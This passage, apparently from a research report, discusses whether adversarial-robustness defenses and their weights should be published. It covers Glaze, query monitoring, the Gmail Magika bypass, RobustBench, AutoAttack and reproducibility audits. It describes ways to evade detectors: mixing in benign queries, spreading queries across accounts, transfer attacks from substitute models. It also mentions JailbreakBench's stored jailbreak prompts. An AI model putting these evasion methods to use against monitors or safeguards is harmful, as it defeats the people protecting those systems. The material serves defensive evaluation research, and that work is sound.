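A broader argument for closed systems is that academic tests are unfair to defenders. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues at IBM Research and Stony Brook University argue that researchers give attackers free, unlimited access to an isolated model, while expecting the defender to make that model nearly perfect without any of the monitoring that protects other computer systems.

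Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who must have full access to the detection model and know much of the hospital's access log, which records about 82,000 requests a week. The researchers estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 of those requests. Anyone with access to both the model and the log would probably be on the technical staff and could bypass the detector altogether.

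Eykholt and colleagues looked at four documented incidents, including one in which Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, left its source code and credentials exposed on a misconfigured server. In each case the attackers or testers had some way of studying the model before they evaded it. Eykholt and colleagues think defenders should concentrate on this period of study, since an attacker searching for an adversarial example normally sends many almost identical queries in a row.

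Eykholt and colleagues tested query monitoring on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Without monitoring, two standard attacks, PGD and a black-box attack, succeeded in all 100 trials. A detector that compared each query with the previous 50 cut this to 7 successes for PGD and 13 for the black-box attack. Attackers who mixed in enough harmless queries still succeeded nearly every time, but they had to make the extra queries and guess how many past queries the detector checked. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that detection at least slows attackers down and gives the defender time to respond.

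Query monitoring is probably the best technical reason for withholding weights. It works only if the attacker has to search for an adversarial example by querying the defender's system. An attacker with a copy of the weights can do the whole search offline and submit only the finished example, which leaves the detector no earlier queries to compare it with. Even without the weights, attackers can train a substitute model and search on that. They can also spread their queries over many accounts, so that a detector has to compare queries across all users.

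The argument applies much better to services that run on the defender's own computers, such as commercial language models, than to Glaze. A forger who has downloaded both Glaze and Stable Diffusion can experiment in private for months. The argument also does not help a researcher who makes a white-box claim, because that claim is about the model in isolation. If the protection comes from the monitoring, the claim should cover the whole system, and outsiders would need to test the monitoring too.

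### Obscurity and dual use

Hall and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy and argue that its side effects undermine security over time. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack on it, so hiding a system does not stop an attacker from finding the flaw first. Like Schneier, they add that other designers learn from published mistakes.

Hall and colleagues give the example of anonymized data. Organizations used to release records such as people's Netflix viewing histories with the names removed, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Skeptics had long doubted this, but most organizations took the risk seriously only after researchers had actually identified people. By then it was too late to withdraw the data. Glazed pictures also stay public after their protection fails, and demonstrating a weakness early reduces the number of people who rely on that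 protection.

Security researchers, though, usually report a flaw privately, give the developer time to fix it and then tell the public. Hönig and colleagues followed this order with Glaze. It works best when a fix reaches everyone exposed, as a web browser update more or less does. A delay gives Glaze's makers time to protect new pictures but does not protect old ones.

The dual-use objection is that publishing a defense's code helps both honest testers and forgers look for weaknesses. Hall and colleagues note that security researchers have faced a version of this objection over encrypted messaging and Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Criminals use both, but so do dissidents and journalists, and researchers have overwhelmingly supported continued work on such tools. This precedent only partly answers the objection for developers in the Glaze team's position. Users of encrypted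 messaging benefit from the tool itself, whereas artists can use Glaze without seeing its code. They would benefit from publication only indirectly, if honest testers found and reported problems faster than forgers exploited them.

Hall and colleagues also mention a difficulty that they think has no good parallel in security. AI systems often optimize a numerical measure, and people who know the measure can game it, so full disclosure can make the system less useful. Hall and colleagues still think openness about such measures has important benefits, and they think decisions about misuse depend on context.

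### Vetted sharing in malware research

Malware detection researchers have long had to deal with dual use, and some share their work only with people they have checked. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) developed a way to disguise malicious Android apps by transplanting code from harmless ones. It fooled both a well-known detector and a hardened version of it with every app their software managed to process, usually in under two minutes. They keep the code and data in a private repository and give other researchers access on request.

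Other researchers set similar conditions. *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021) describes a tool that generates disguised malware, which its developers share only for academic uses that their ethics committee approves. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious add-ons for AI agents, has the most detailed procedure. The detection software is public, but anyone who wants the complete malicious files must supply an institutional affiliation and a verifiable email address, explain the intended research, and promise not to pass the files on. Applicants must also acknowledge how far the cleanup of the malicious add-ons has progressed.

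Not everyone thinks vetting is necessary. The code for *DroidBreaker* (2026), another attack on Android malware detectors, is public under a license that prohibits harmful uses. The paper argues that openness allows fair comparisons and better countermeasures. The license is unlikely to deter criminals, so publishing the code in practice meant accepting the risk of misuse.

In all these cases, the researchers restrict the attack or the malware, so the field is a poor precedent for keeping a defense closed. *Whetstones* (2026) adopts the opposite policy. Its developers publish their whole malware detector, including the training procedure, but withhold the working code of the adversary they built to test it. They reason that the detector is hard to evade even for someone who knows how it works, because the malware has to look harmless in eight aspects of its behavior at once. They consider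 a working attack easy to misuse. This policy makes sense only if developers are confident that their defense does not depend on secrecy.

Still, the procedure could work for defenses. Glaze's makers could in principle give their code to university researchers who agree not to pass it on. This would let independent researchers attack the real system without giving every forger access to it. But somebody has to vet the applicants, the developer may turn away the most troublesome ones, and people without an institution are usually left out. When access fails altogether, other researchers may be unable to check the work. Pierazzi and colleagues complain that they could not properly re-evaluate an earlier attack on Android detectors because its code was unavailable and the paper left out necessary details.

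### What secrecy buys

Secrecy probably makes a defense harder to attack for a time, but nobody has published a measure of how much it helped Glaze. Three months after Glaze's release in March 2023, its makers knew of no successful attack, and the noisy upscaling attack became public in June 2024. Those fifteen months are weak evidence that secrecy worked, because the necessary tools had existed all along and a forger who succeeded had no reason to announce it.

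In the outside test, noisy upscaling reached a median success rate of about 40% or more against each of Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which had public code, and Glaze, which did not. Closed code gave Glaze no obvious advantage. The comparison is rough because the tools differ in other ways. It also cannot show how Glaze would have fared against an attack that exploited its code, because noisy upscaling did not exploit any tool's code.

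Gmail is a rare case in which the risk of releasing weights has been measured. Google had published Magika, a small neural network that identifies file types, and Gmail used the same weights to choose which specialized scanner examined each attachment. An attacker who fooled Magika could send a malicious file to the wrong scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues did this with Gmail's permission (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, 2025). Using the public weights, they fooled Magika about 90% of the time by changing ten bytes or fewer. They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to one of their own accounts, though they had to remove the file extension first.

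A further experiment measured what would happen if Google kept the production weights private. Ten-byte attacks developed on a single substitute succeeded only 35% of the time against a retrained model with the same design. Secrecy helped, but the benefit shrank as the attackers trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once, and with enough substitutes the attack came close to its original strength. Secretly changing which parts of each file the model read also helped at first, until the attackers trained up to 4,096 variants and pushed their success rate back above 90%.

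Nasr and colleagues got much better results with a secret key, which they used to scramble each file's bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, before passing them to the model. Attackers who trained 512 substitute models with other keys succeeded only about 20% of the time, even when they changed 50 bytes. Google has deployed this version in Gmail. It is still vulnerable to someone who obtains the key and weights, and attackers who query the deployed model directly do better than those who rely on substitutes.

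Even these figures are hard to translate into an attacker's effort. Malware that still runs after 1,000 changed bytes is as useful to its author as malware with only ten changed, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that counting bytes does not fully capture the effort involved. Their most effective protection also did not require a secret design. They published the defense's code and an explanation of how it works, and Google keeps only the key and the production weights secret.

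## Leaderboards and conferences that check artifacts

Authors who do not want to publish a model can give it to an independent evaluator, who tests it, reports the result and keeps the weights private. This answers the most obvious complaint about closed defenses, that only their developers have tested them, without giving every attacker a copy of the model.

RobustBench, a leaderboard of robust image classifiers that a group of university researchers set up in 2020, follows this principle. Its organizers require entrants to give them the weights, but not to publish them. Most entrants have published them anyway, and the cases where the leaderboard's standard test gave badly wrong results suggest that publication matters.

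### Getting a model onto RobustBench

The organizers rank models separately by dataset and type of attack. For ℓ∞ attacks the budget is the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Croce and colleagues accept a model only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients are not zero in general, which excludes defenses that round their inputs.
- It contains no randomness, so the same image always gets the same answer.
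- It does not run an optimization procedure each time it classifies an image.

Defenses that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. Randomness makes the gradient noisy and robust accuracy ambiguous, since the model may get an image right on one run and wrong on the next. Computing the gradient through an optimization loop takes a great deal of compute. Researchers can still attack such defenses, but they usually have to design an attack by hand for each one, and the organizers knew of no standard test that worked across all of them. They preferred reliable results to accepting more kinds of defenses, but admitted that this could bias the leaderboard and promised to relax the rules if better tests appeared. The project description that Croce and colleagues published with their April 2025 software release still included the rules.

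RobustBench gives an independent check mainly to the defenses that need it least. Its rules exclude thermometer encoding and most purification with diffusion models, the kinds of defense whose claims have tended to fail. The best entries in 2021 were all variants of adversarial training, which had already survived years of attacks.

Authors must also have a publicly available paper, which can be a preprint, and share the checkpoint, though "not necessarily publicly". The 2021 rules allow a temporary exception for authors who have run the standard test themselves but have not yet shared the checkpoint. The organizers mark such an entry as unverified and may remove it if the checkpoint never arrives.

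To submit a model to RobustBench, authors run the benchmark on 10,000 test images and open a request on GitHub. The form has a field for the result the paper originally reported, so anyone can see how far the benchmark result falls below it. Authors who want to keep their checkpoint private can email it to the organizers, who list the model but leave it out of the Model Zoo, RobustBench's public collection of downloadable models.

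### How AutoAttack works

The standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) and designed to need no tuning. They had noticed that even authors who tried to follow the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues could produce a poor evaluation, and they blamed the number of settings an attacker has to choose for each new defense. Croce and Hein both later helped set up RobustBench.

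AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. Each one tries only the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

The first is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a poor choice can make a weak model look strong. The new version takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of twice the perturbation budget so that it explores widely before making small adjustments. It checks its progress at set points, the first after 22 steps. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It does the same if neither the best result nor the step size has changed since the last check.

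The second attack uses the same search with a different loss, which fixes a surprisingly simple way for an evaluation to go wrong. A classifier gives each class a score, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, turns these scores into probabilities. If the model is extremely confident, the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1 and the gradient to 0. Multiplying every score by 1,000 can produce this effect without changing a single answer. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a ratio:

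DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, max z_i is the highest score of any wrong class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Suppose the top three scores are 10, 6 and 2, and the correct class scores 10. The loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5, so the attack still has a gradient to follow. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

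The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's prediction. The last, Square Attack, is a black-box method that makes up to 5,000 queries per image. It doesn't use gradients, so it can expose a model whose gradients mislead the other three attacks.

A tutorial in the RobustBench software runs only the first two attacks in the sequence, on 50 images. The model classified 46 of the unaltered images correctly. The first attack made it misclassify 19 of those, and the second added one more, which left 26 of the 50 correct, or 52%. A basic PGD attack from another library had left 58%. The difference is only three images, but an author who stopped at PGD would have reported the higher number.

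Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. They intended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy can be very close to the true value. One RobustBench entry from 2020 is proven robust on 32.24% of test images and classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. However, that model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and most entries have no such proven lower bound.

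### Why the organizers run the test themselves

The leaderboard's organizers rerun AutoAttack themselves to confirm that reported results are reproducible, even though authors can download it for free and run it on their own. Even honest authors take shortcuts, usually to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack, which it describes as too weak to matter for its models, and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its figures were about half a percentage point higher than those on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and tests its baselines in the same way, so its comparisons are fair. But half a point can change a ranking, because only 0.38 points separate fourth place from fifth on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

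Like any rerun, the organizers' test can share the blind spots of the attack it uses. They learned this from a model by Xiao and colleagues, which uses the k-Winners-Take-All defense. The paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack brought this down to 18.50%. But Square Attack, which came last, had removed more than ten percentage points that the white-box attacks had missed. This is a common sign of masked gradients, so the organizers ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. (The 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues obtained was for a different, adversarially trained model with the same defense.)

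AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points, or 20 images out of 10,000, after the white-box attacks have finished. The organizers flag the entry, try further attacks and invite other people to do the same. In 2021 the Xiao model was the only one flagged. The warning is a sensible use of a known symptom, but it won't appear if all four attacks fail for the same reason. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, as it appeared online in April 2026, the warning column is marked "Unknown" for 31 of the 98 defenses, and all 31 date from 2021 or earlier.

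### Where the standard test fell short

For each model, RobustBench publishes the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained. In April 2026 the two figures were identical for 82 of the 98 CIFAR-10 defenses. For another 12, the authors' own evaluation had produced a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, by at most 0.37 points.

The remaining four, including the Xiao model, lost more than two points each. The other three each add to a model that someone else had already trained. Two use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, and one adds a stable neural ODE, a block based on differential equations. RobustBench lists another MeanSparse entry with the same pattern on its leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

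| Addition | Dataset | Original model, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

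AutoAttack alone would have shown an improvement in every row. Under a suitable attack, each modified model does slightly or clearly worse than the original, so the apparent gain was probably an artifact of the test. There is no sign that MeanSparse helps, but the differences in the last columns are too small to prove that it does harm, since the original models have faced different attacks.

The successful attacks used fairly ordinary methods. For MeanSparse, the attackers used AutoAttack's PGD variants with the gradient approximation that Athalye and colleagues had introduced in 2018. For the neural ODE, they made adversarial examples on the original model and transferred them to the modified one. This second attack needed the original model's weights, which an earlier team had released publicly. Somebody also had to work out why the standard attack might fail against each defense. A leaderboard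 with a few volunteer organizers can do this occasionally, but not for every submission.

AutoAttack's figures are probably close to correct for the ordinary adversarially trained models among the 82 whose two figures agree. A newer attack called MALT lowered two CIFAR-100 entries by only 0.01 and 0.06 points, and some older models have withstood years of attempts. But nobody records failed attacks on the leaderboard, so an entry that experts tried hard to break looks the same as one that nobody has examined since the AutoAttack evaluation.

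### How many of the models are private

The 2021 paper lists 127 leaderboard entries across seven combinations of dataset and attack type, of which 89, or about 70%, were in the public model collection. Most of the missing entries were from the main CIFAR-10 ranking, where only 39 of 63 were in the collection.

Some of the 38 models are missing for reasons other than secrecy. The organizers needed each team's permission to redistribute its model, accepted only models written in the PyTorch software library, and had not yet added some others. The best-known missing model is the original adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by Madry and colleagues, whose weights have been public for years and which researchers routinely use to test new attacks. Other authors asked the organizers to leave their models out, but the totals do not show how many.

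The more recent figures suggest that few authors use the private option. Excluding the undefended baseline model, the April 2026 ranking for CIFAR-10 has 98 defenses, and the collection that accompanied the April 2025 release has 75 of them. The other 23 date from 2021 or earlier and rank 30th or lower. They include all 14 defenses that score below 41%, so the organizers seem to have focused on the stronger models. On CIFAR-100, the ranking and the collection each have 38 models.

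Every defense on these two rankings dated 2022 or later can therefore be downloaded. RobustBench does not require publication, but in practice publication is nearly universal among its entries. This may be partly self-selection, since a team that wants to keep its weights private may never submit them.

When a model really is private, the organizers can rerun the standard test and attack the model themselves, but outsiders can use an attack that needs the weights only by persuading an organizer to run it. This is a large gap, because the standard figure in the table above was misleading until someone tried an attack suited to the defense. Query access would not be a good substitute for the weights. RayS, an earlier leaderboard built around a black-box attack that uses only the model's final answer, tended to report higher robustness than the defenses' own papers, according to Croce and colleagues,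 even though the attack was among the best of its kind.

### What happens when the custodians stop

The arrangement also depends on the maintainers staying active. According to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, RobustBench's code last changed on 31 March 2025 and its latest package release was on 11 April 2025. A copy of SourcePulse's page *robustbench by RobustBench* stored in February 2026 shows no code changes for 11 months and no new issues or proposed changes in the previous 30 days. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings from April 2026 contain nothing dated after 2024.

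Researchers still rely on RobustBench. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) calls it the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. But there is no sign of new entries, so researchers who propose new defenses run AutoAttack themselves and compare their results with the old rankings, without the independent check that RobustBench was meant to provide.

Publicly released weights survive this kind of decline much better than private ones, because anyone can copy the Model Zoo and keep testing its models. A checkpoint that only the organizers have is useful only while they have time to run attacks on it, and a reader years later has to trust the result they reported.

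### Other ways to organize the checking

RobustML, an older website, collected authors' robustness claims and invited other people to submit evaluations, with no standard attack and no restrictions on the type of model. In principle, this suits unusual defenses much better than RobustBench does, because every evaluation can be adaptive. But the site depended entirely on volunteers, and Croce and colleagues found that evaluations did not arrive often enough to give a full picture of the field. Designing an adaptive attack takes a lot of work, and few researchers will do it just to add an evaluation to someone else's website. RobustBench's standard test at least ensures that every verified entry has faced a competent attack.

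Competitions attract more effort. NeurIPS hosted contests in 2017 and 2018 to find the most robust models, but each had a deadline, so the results covered only the defenses and attacks available at the time. Madry's group at MIT ran two challenges in 2017, one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on CIFAR-10. It published the architecture and training code but at first kept the weights secret, so that outsiders had to attack through substitute models. It then released the weights and invited white-box attacks. This seems a good sequence for a defense that claims to resist both black-box and white-box attacks, because releasing the weights first would have made the black-box test meaningless.

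Publishing the weights brought a different problem. So many researchers tested new attacks on Madry's models that, by 2021, the best attack on the CIFAR-10 model beat the second best by only 0.03 percentage points. Croce and colleagues worried that some attacks had overfitted to a few standard models, and they built the Model Zoo partly to give attackers more models to test. Releasing a model therefore helps researchers evaluate that defense and also develop attacks that will test later ones.

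JailbreakBench, a 2024 language-model benchmark whose team includes several of RobustBench's founders, collects the artifacts of attacks as well as defenses. Its repository stores the jailbreak prompts that attackers used, so other people can check whether the prompts work and try them on new defenses. This is useful when a model's weights are unavailable. But a defense that stops the stored prompts may still fail against prompts designed to get around it.

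### What conferences ask for

Conferences could in theory require release for every defense paper, including the kinds that RobustBench excludes, but NeurIPS requires only "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility" when authors do not release code, according to its 2024 checklist, reproduced in *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity*. Authors should explain how to reproduce a new algorithm, and should provide either access to a new model or a way to rebuild it. They can do this by releasing a checkpoint, giving detailed instructions, or hosting a version that people can query. If the model is closed, they may limit access, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to check the results.

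These rules make sense for a conference that covers all of machine learning. Readers of most papers want to know whether a method works when somebody else tries it, and good instructions are enough for that. To check a white-box robustness claim, outsiders need the original weights to attack, and neither instructions nor a hosted model provides them.

Security conferences have moved further towards release. In 2025 USENIX Security, one of the largest, adopted a policy that authors share their artifacts by default and justify anything they withhold. Many security conferences also have artifact committees, whose volunteers examine what authors submit. Their badges typically distinguish between artifacts that are available, artifacts that function and results that the committee reproduced. Even the highest badge certifies only a rerun, since nobody expects committee members to invent a stronger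 attack in the few weeks they have. For a robustness claim, the availability badge may be more useful, because it means other people can try stronger attacks later.

### A promise to release later

*Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* also shows how leaderboard maintainers and a conference with a checklist can each leave it to the other to check artifacts. The paper proposes a modification to already trained models that takes little computation. During classification, the network sets an internal value to zero if its magnitude falls below a threshold, a small fraction of the largest value that the layer produced on the training images. This raised a public CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 71.70%, and the abstract reports the best robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard for three datasets.

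The checklist asks whether the paper provides open access to its data and code. The authors answered "NA", which the guidelines reserve for papers without experiments that need code. They said they would submit the architecture and weights to RobustBench and publish them once RobustBench had certified the results. In April 2026, nearly two years after the paper appeared, neither the CIFAR-10 nor the CIFAR-100 ranking included the model. The authors may never have submitted it, or the organizers may not have processed it.

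RobustBench does not offer certification, so its organizers could have confirmed the 71.70% only as an upper bound from a standard attack. The result calls for caution because the method resembles MeanSparse, which also suppresses small internal values and whose gains under AutoAttack disappeared when attackers approximated the gradient. The paper reporting 71.70% includes tests with adaptive and transfer attacks, and its authors believe the improvement is real. They may be right, but the resemblance is close enough that an outside attack would be more informative than a certificate.

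Outsiders do not have to wait for the release, because the original weights are public and the paper gives the threshold rule and its one setting. Applying the rule takes a single pass through the training images and no retraining, so anyone with a graphics card could rebuild the modified model almost exactly and attack it. If the defense had been trained from scratch, outsiders would have had no original model to test until the promised release.

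## How often defense papers release code and weights that work

Requiring authors to release working models would achieve little if nearly all of them already did. Nearly all recent RobustBench entries can be downloaded, but teams that enter a leaderboard may be more open than others.

The best evidence on adversarial defenses in general comes from *AutoAdvExBench*, a March 2025 benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break published defenses. Its developers, at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, first needed a large collection of defenses with code that ran.

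### From 612,495 papers to 46

The developers started with 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted in the previous ten years on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before formal publication. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then picked out 1,652 that might propose a defense. The developers dropped papers with no link to GitHub or another popular code host and sorted the rest by hand, leaving 211 distinct defenses with code. They managed to run the code for 46 papers.

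The share of defense papers that release code is higher than 211 out of 1,652, or 13%. Many of the 1,652 papers are probably not defenses, because the developers accepted a fairly high rate of false positives at that stage to avoid missing real ones. The 211 also leave out many defenses that have code. Dozens of papers propose variants of adversarial training that differ in how the model learns but call for the same attack, and the developers kept only a few of them. If a third of the 1,652 papers were not defenses, and one other paper with code was left out for each of the 211, the rate would be 38%. Those two assumptions are invented, and others just as reasonable would give quite different answers.

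In the last step, the developers tried to run the code from 211 papers, and it worked for 46 of them, or 22%. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or from missing instructions for installing the code or training a model. The developers gave up on a defense after a few hours, and they stress that they are not accusing the papers of errors, since often they just couldn't recreate the right software environment. Someone determined to break one particular defense would presumably keep trying for longer, so the 22% is best read as the share of defenses that outsiders can test in a few hours.

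Even this may overstate how often the original authors released working code, because the collection includes some third-party implementations. A paper could count as working because somebody else had rewritten its defense. The developers also warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings, and that a successful attack on their version does not conclusively break the original. The complaint about training instructions suggests that usable checkpoints were sometimes missing, since people who only want to attack a model don't need to train one if they have a checkpoint.

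### How many releases include the trained model

In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues at the University of Florida examined 744 papers that involved training a machine-learning model, published at four leading computer security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They looked for code in the papers, on the authors' websites and through search engines, and found it for 298 papers (40%). For about 1% of papers, promised code had not appeared or the linked repository was empty, in some cases years after publication.

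They then tried to run all 298 releases, allowing up to an hour for setup and debugging and up to ten hours for training. The results were poor:

- 56% did not run.
- 20% ran and came within 5% of the paper's results.
- 4% ran but gave different results.
- Most of the others ran but lacked parameters, files or any output to compare with the paper. One program printed only "DONE!".

The time limits were strict, especially for models that take weeks to train, but the scoring was lenient. When reviewers got different results from the same code, the team recorded the best.

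Only 17% of the releases included a trained model, which is about 51 of the 298 releases and roughly 7% of all 744 papers. For anyone who wants to re-attack a model, the 17% is the most worrying figure in the study, because an attacker can find an old library or fix a broken file path but can't recover a checkpoint that the original team never published. Olszewski and colleagues often found code that tried to load a trained model missing from the repository, with no indication of where to get it.

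The 7% comes from a sample that covers every use of machine learning in security, including password guessing and a classifier for website cookies, so it is not an estimate for adversarial defenses. Most of these papers do not claim that a particular model resists attack, so their authors have less reason to publish weights. The rate for defense papers is probably higher than 7%, and RobustBench suggests that it is much higher for image classifiers trained to be robust.

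Releasing the weights can save a lot of work even when nobody plans to attack the model. Olszewski and colleagues took less than ten minutes to reproduce the results of the cookie classifier, which came with trained models and thorough instructions.

Readers who found no code could seldom rely on the paper's description instead. Only 312 of the 744 papers fully described their hyperparameters, and 267 did not describe them at all. About nine in ten authors who withheld data gave no reason, and the rest said the data were sensitive or proprietary.

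### Thirteen defenses that all had code

In 2020, by contrast, Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defenses, and the code for all of them was public or available on request. If that were typical, voluntary release would be working well.

The defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked probably aren't typical. They chose which defenses to attack, and one without code would have been an unattractive choice. They also chose from leading machine-learning conferences, whose authors may share more than those at security conferences. Code that is available on request may not be available to everyone, since authors have more reason to answer a well-known research group than an unknown student. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found complete code for only four of the nine defenses they examined. Sharing may have improved by 2020, but the two samples are too small and were chosen too differently to tell.

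The same selection affects the published record of broken defenses. If attackers prefer defenses with working code, defenses published without code or weights will seldom be listed as broken, however weak they are.

### More sharing, but incomplete code

Researchers now share code and data much more often, with little compulsion. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers all papers at five leading AI conferences and finds that the share with both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The rise began before conferences introduced reproducibility checklists.

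*Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues, 2026) found that sharing has also increased steadily in security research, though with large differences between subfields. The study used an automated tool to find links to code and data in close to 9,000 papers published at the four leading security conferences since 2000. It is the largest count so far, but a link shows only that authors shared something.

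Recent audits suggest that much of what authors share is incomplete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to compare 100 randomly chosen experimental papers with their code. The agent found code for 87 of them, an impressive rate for a conference that does not require release. But it located the code behind every result it tried to trace for only 8 of the 100. It also reported 609 discrepancies, many of them cases where the code did not do what the paper described. Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of these and judged 10% to be wrong or trivial, so most of the discrepancies seem to be real.

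SAI, a company co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist, tried to rerun the experiments in all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. These papers were the top 0.7% of submissions, but only 104 had public code. SAI reproduced more than 80% of the claims in just eight papers. That was eight of 105 completed attempts (7.6%) according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, and eight of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims (8.7%) according to another report, 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026).

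Money is part of the explanation, because few outsiders will spend thousands of dollars to check someone else's work. The median cost of fully reproducing one of these papers was about $8,900, and for 17 papers it exceeded $100,000.

In one case, SAI found from a released checkpoint that a method trained 6.31% of the base model's parameters, about eight times the 0.77% advertised in the paper. Outsiders could catch the mistake because the weights had been published.

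A much larger exercise gave somewhat better results. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face ran a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used AI coding agents to check 2,226 ICML papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that an automated judge accepted at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 12% (266 papers). In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was contradicted or disputed. Missing artifacts accounted for many of the inconclusive cases.

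These figures are rough. Under the scoring rules in Hugging Face (2026), reproducing a claim at toy scale earned half marks, different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some refutations turned out to be wrong. One confirmed error was a flawed theorem about robustness. Outsiders can often check a theorem from the paper alone, which is unusual for a robustness claim.

The low scores in these audits are in one way too pessimistic for adversarial defenses, because outsiders can re-attack a defense without the code behind every table and figure. They need a model that loads, classifies images as the paper reports and lets them compute gradients. A messy repository may be enough if it includes the right checkpoint. Without that checkpoint, they have to train a substitute, even if the code is tidy.

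### What artifact committees have changed

Olszewski and colleagues also tested whether artifact committees had led more authors to release code. USENIX Security introduced its committee in 2020, so they compared the share of papers with code before 2020 with the share from 2020 onwards. They shuffled the data between the two periods 10,000 times, and 6.8% of the shuffles produced a bigger difference than the real one (p = 0.068). They concluded that the difference was not statistically significant.

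That result is weak evidence about whether committees work. The comparison pooled all four conferences, but only USENIX Security had a committee during those years, so the other three would have diluted any effect. The test also had little power if, as the description suggests, it shuffled ten yearly figures, because there are only 120 ways to divide ten years into groups of seven and three. A significant result would have been just as hard to interpret, because sharing was rising across the field.

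*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, is better suited to the question. It examined 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023 at four other security conferences. ACSAC and WiSec had introduced artifact evaluation committees in 2017, while AsiaCCS and EuroS&P had none. Of the papers, 579 (29%) had artifacts, and 35% of those artifacts ran. Only 78 papers (3.9%) had an artifact that ran and was designed to reproduce the paper's results. Machine-learning papers did slightly better than the rest. 36% of them had artifacts, and 39% of those artifacts ran.

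At ACSAC, artifacts that had gone through the committee were more likely to run than those that had not, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec the interval was −18 to 27 points, so its committee may have helped considerably or not at all.

Differences in procedure may explain some of ACSAC's advantage. Its evaluators spend about a month working with authors, who can fix problems as they come up and must promise to keep the artifact online permanently. WiSec's evaluators try what authors have sent and report the outcome. But submission was voluntary at both conferences, and authors with well-organized code may have been more willing to submit it, in which case some of the advantage would have existed without a committee.

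USENIX Security's move in 2025 to sharing by default offers a look at what a stronger rule does. The statistics page *USENIX Security* gives the number of artifacts that earned each badge:

| Year | Available | Functional | Results reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 107 | 98 | 65 |
| 2023 | 138 | 119 | 96 |
| 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 |
| 2025 | 394 | 204 | 150 |

The number of availability badges nearly tripled in 2025, while the number of badges for reproduced results rose by about half. In 2024, 70% of the available artifacts also had the badge for reproduced results, compared with 38% in 2025. Many of the additional authors seem to have done no more than meet the new requirement.

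Some researchers who earned badges would probably have posted their code without one, so the jump in badges overstates the change in sharing. That may be why Vansteenhuyse and colleagues find that recent policy changes have not consistently increased sharing. The changes did coincide with a move to more stable hosting services, which matters to anyone who wants the files several years later.

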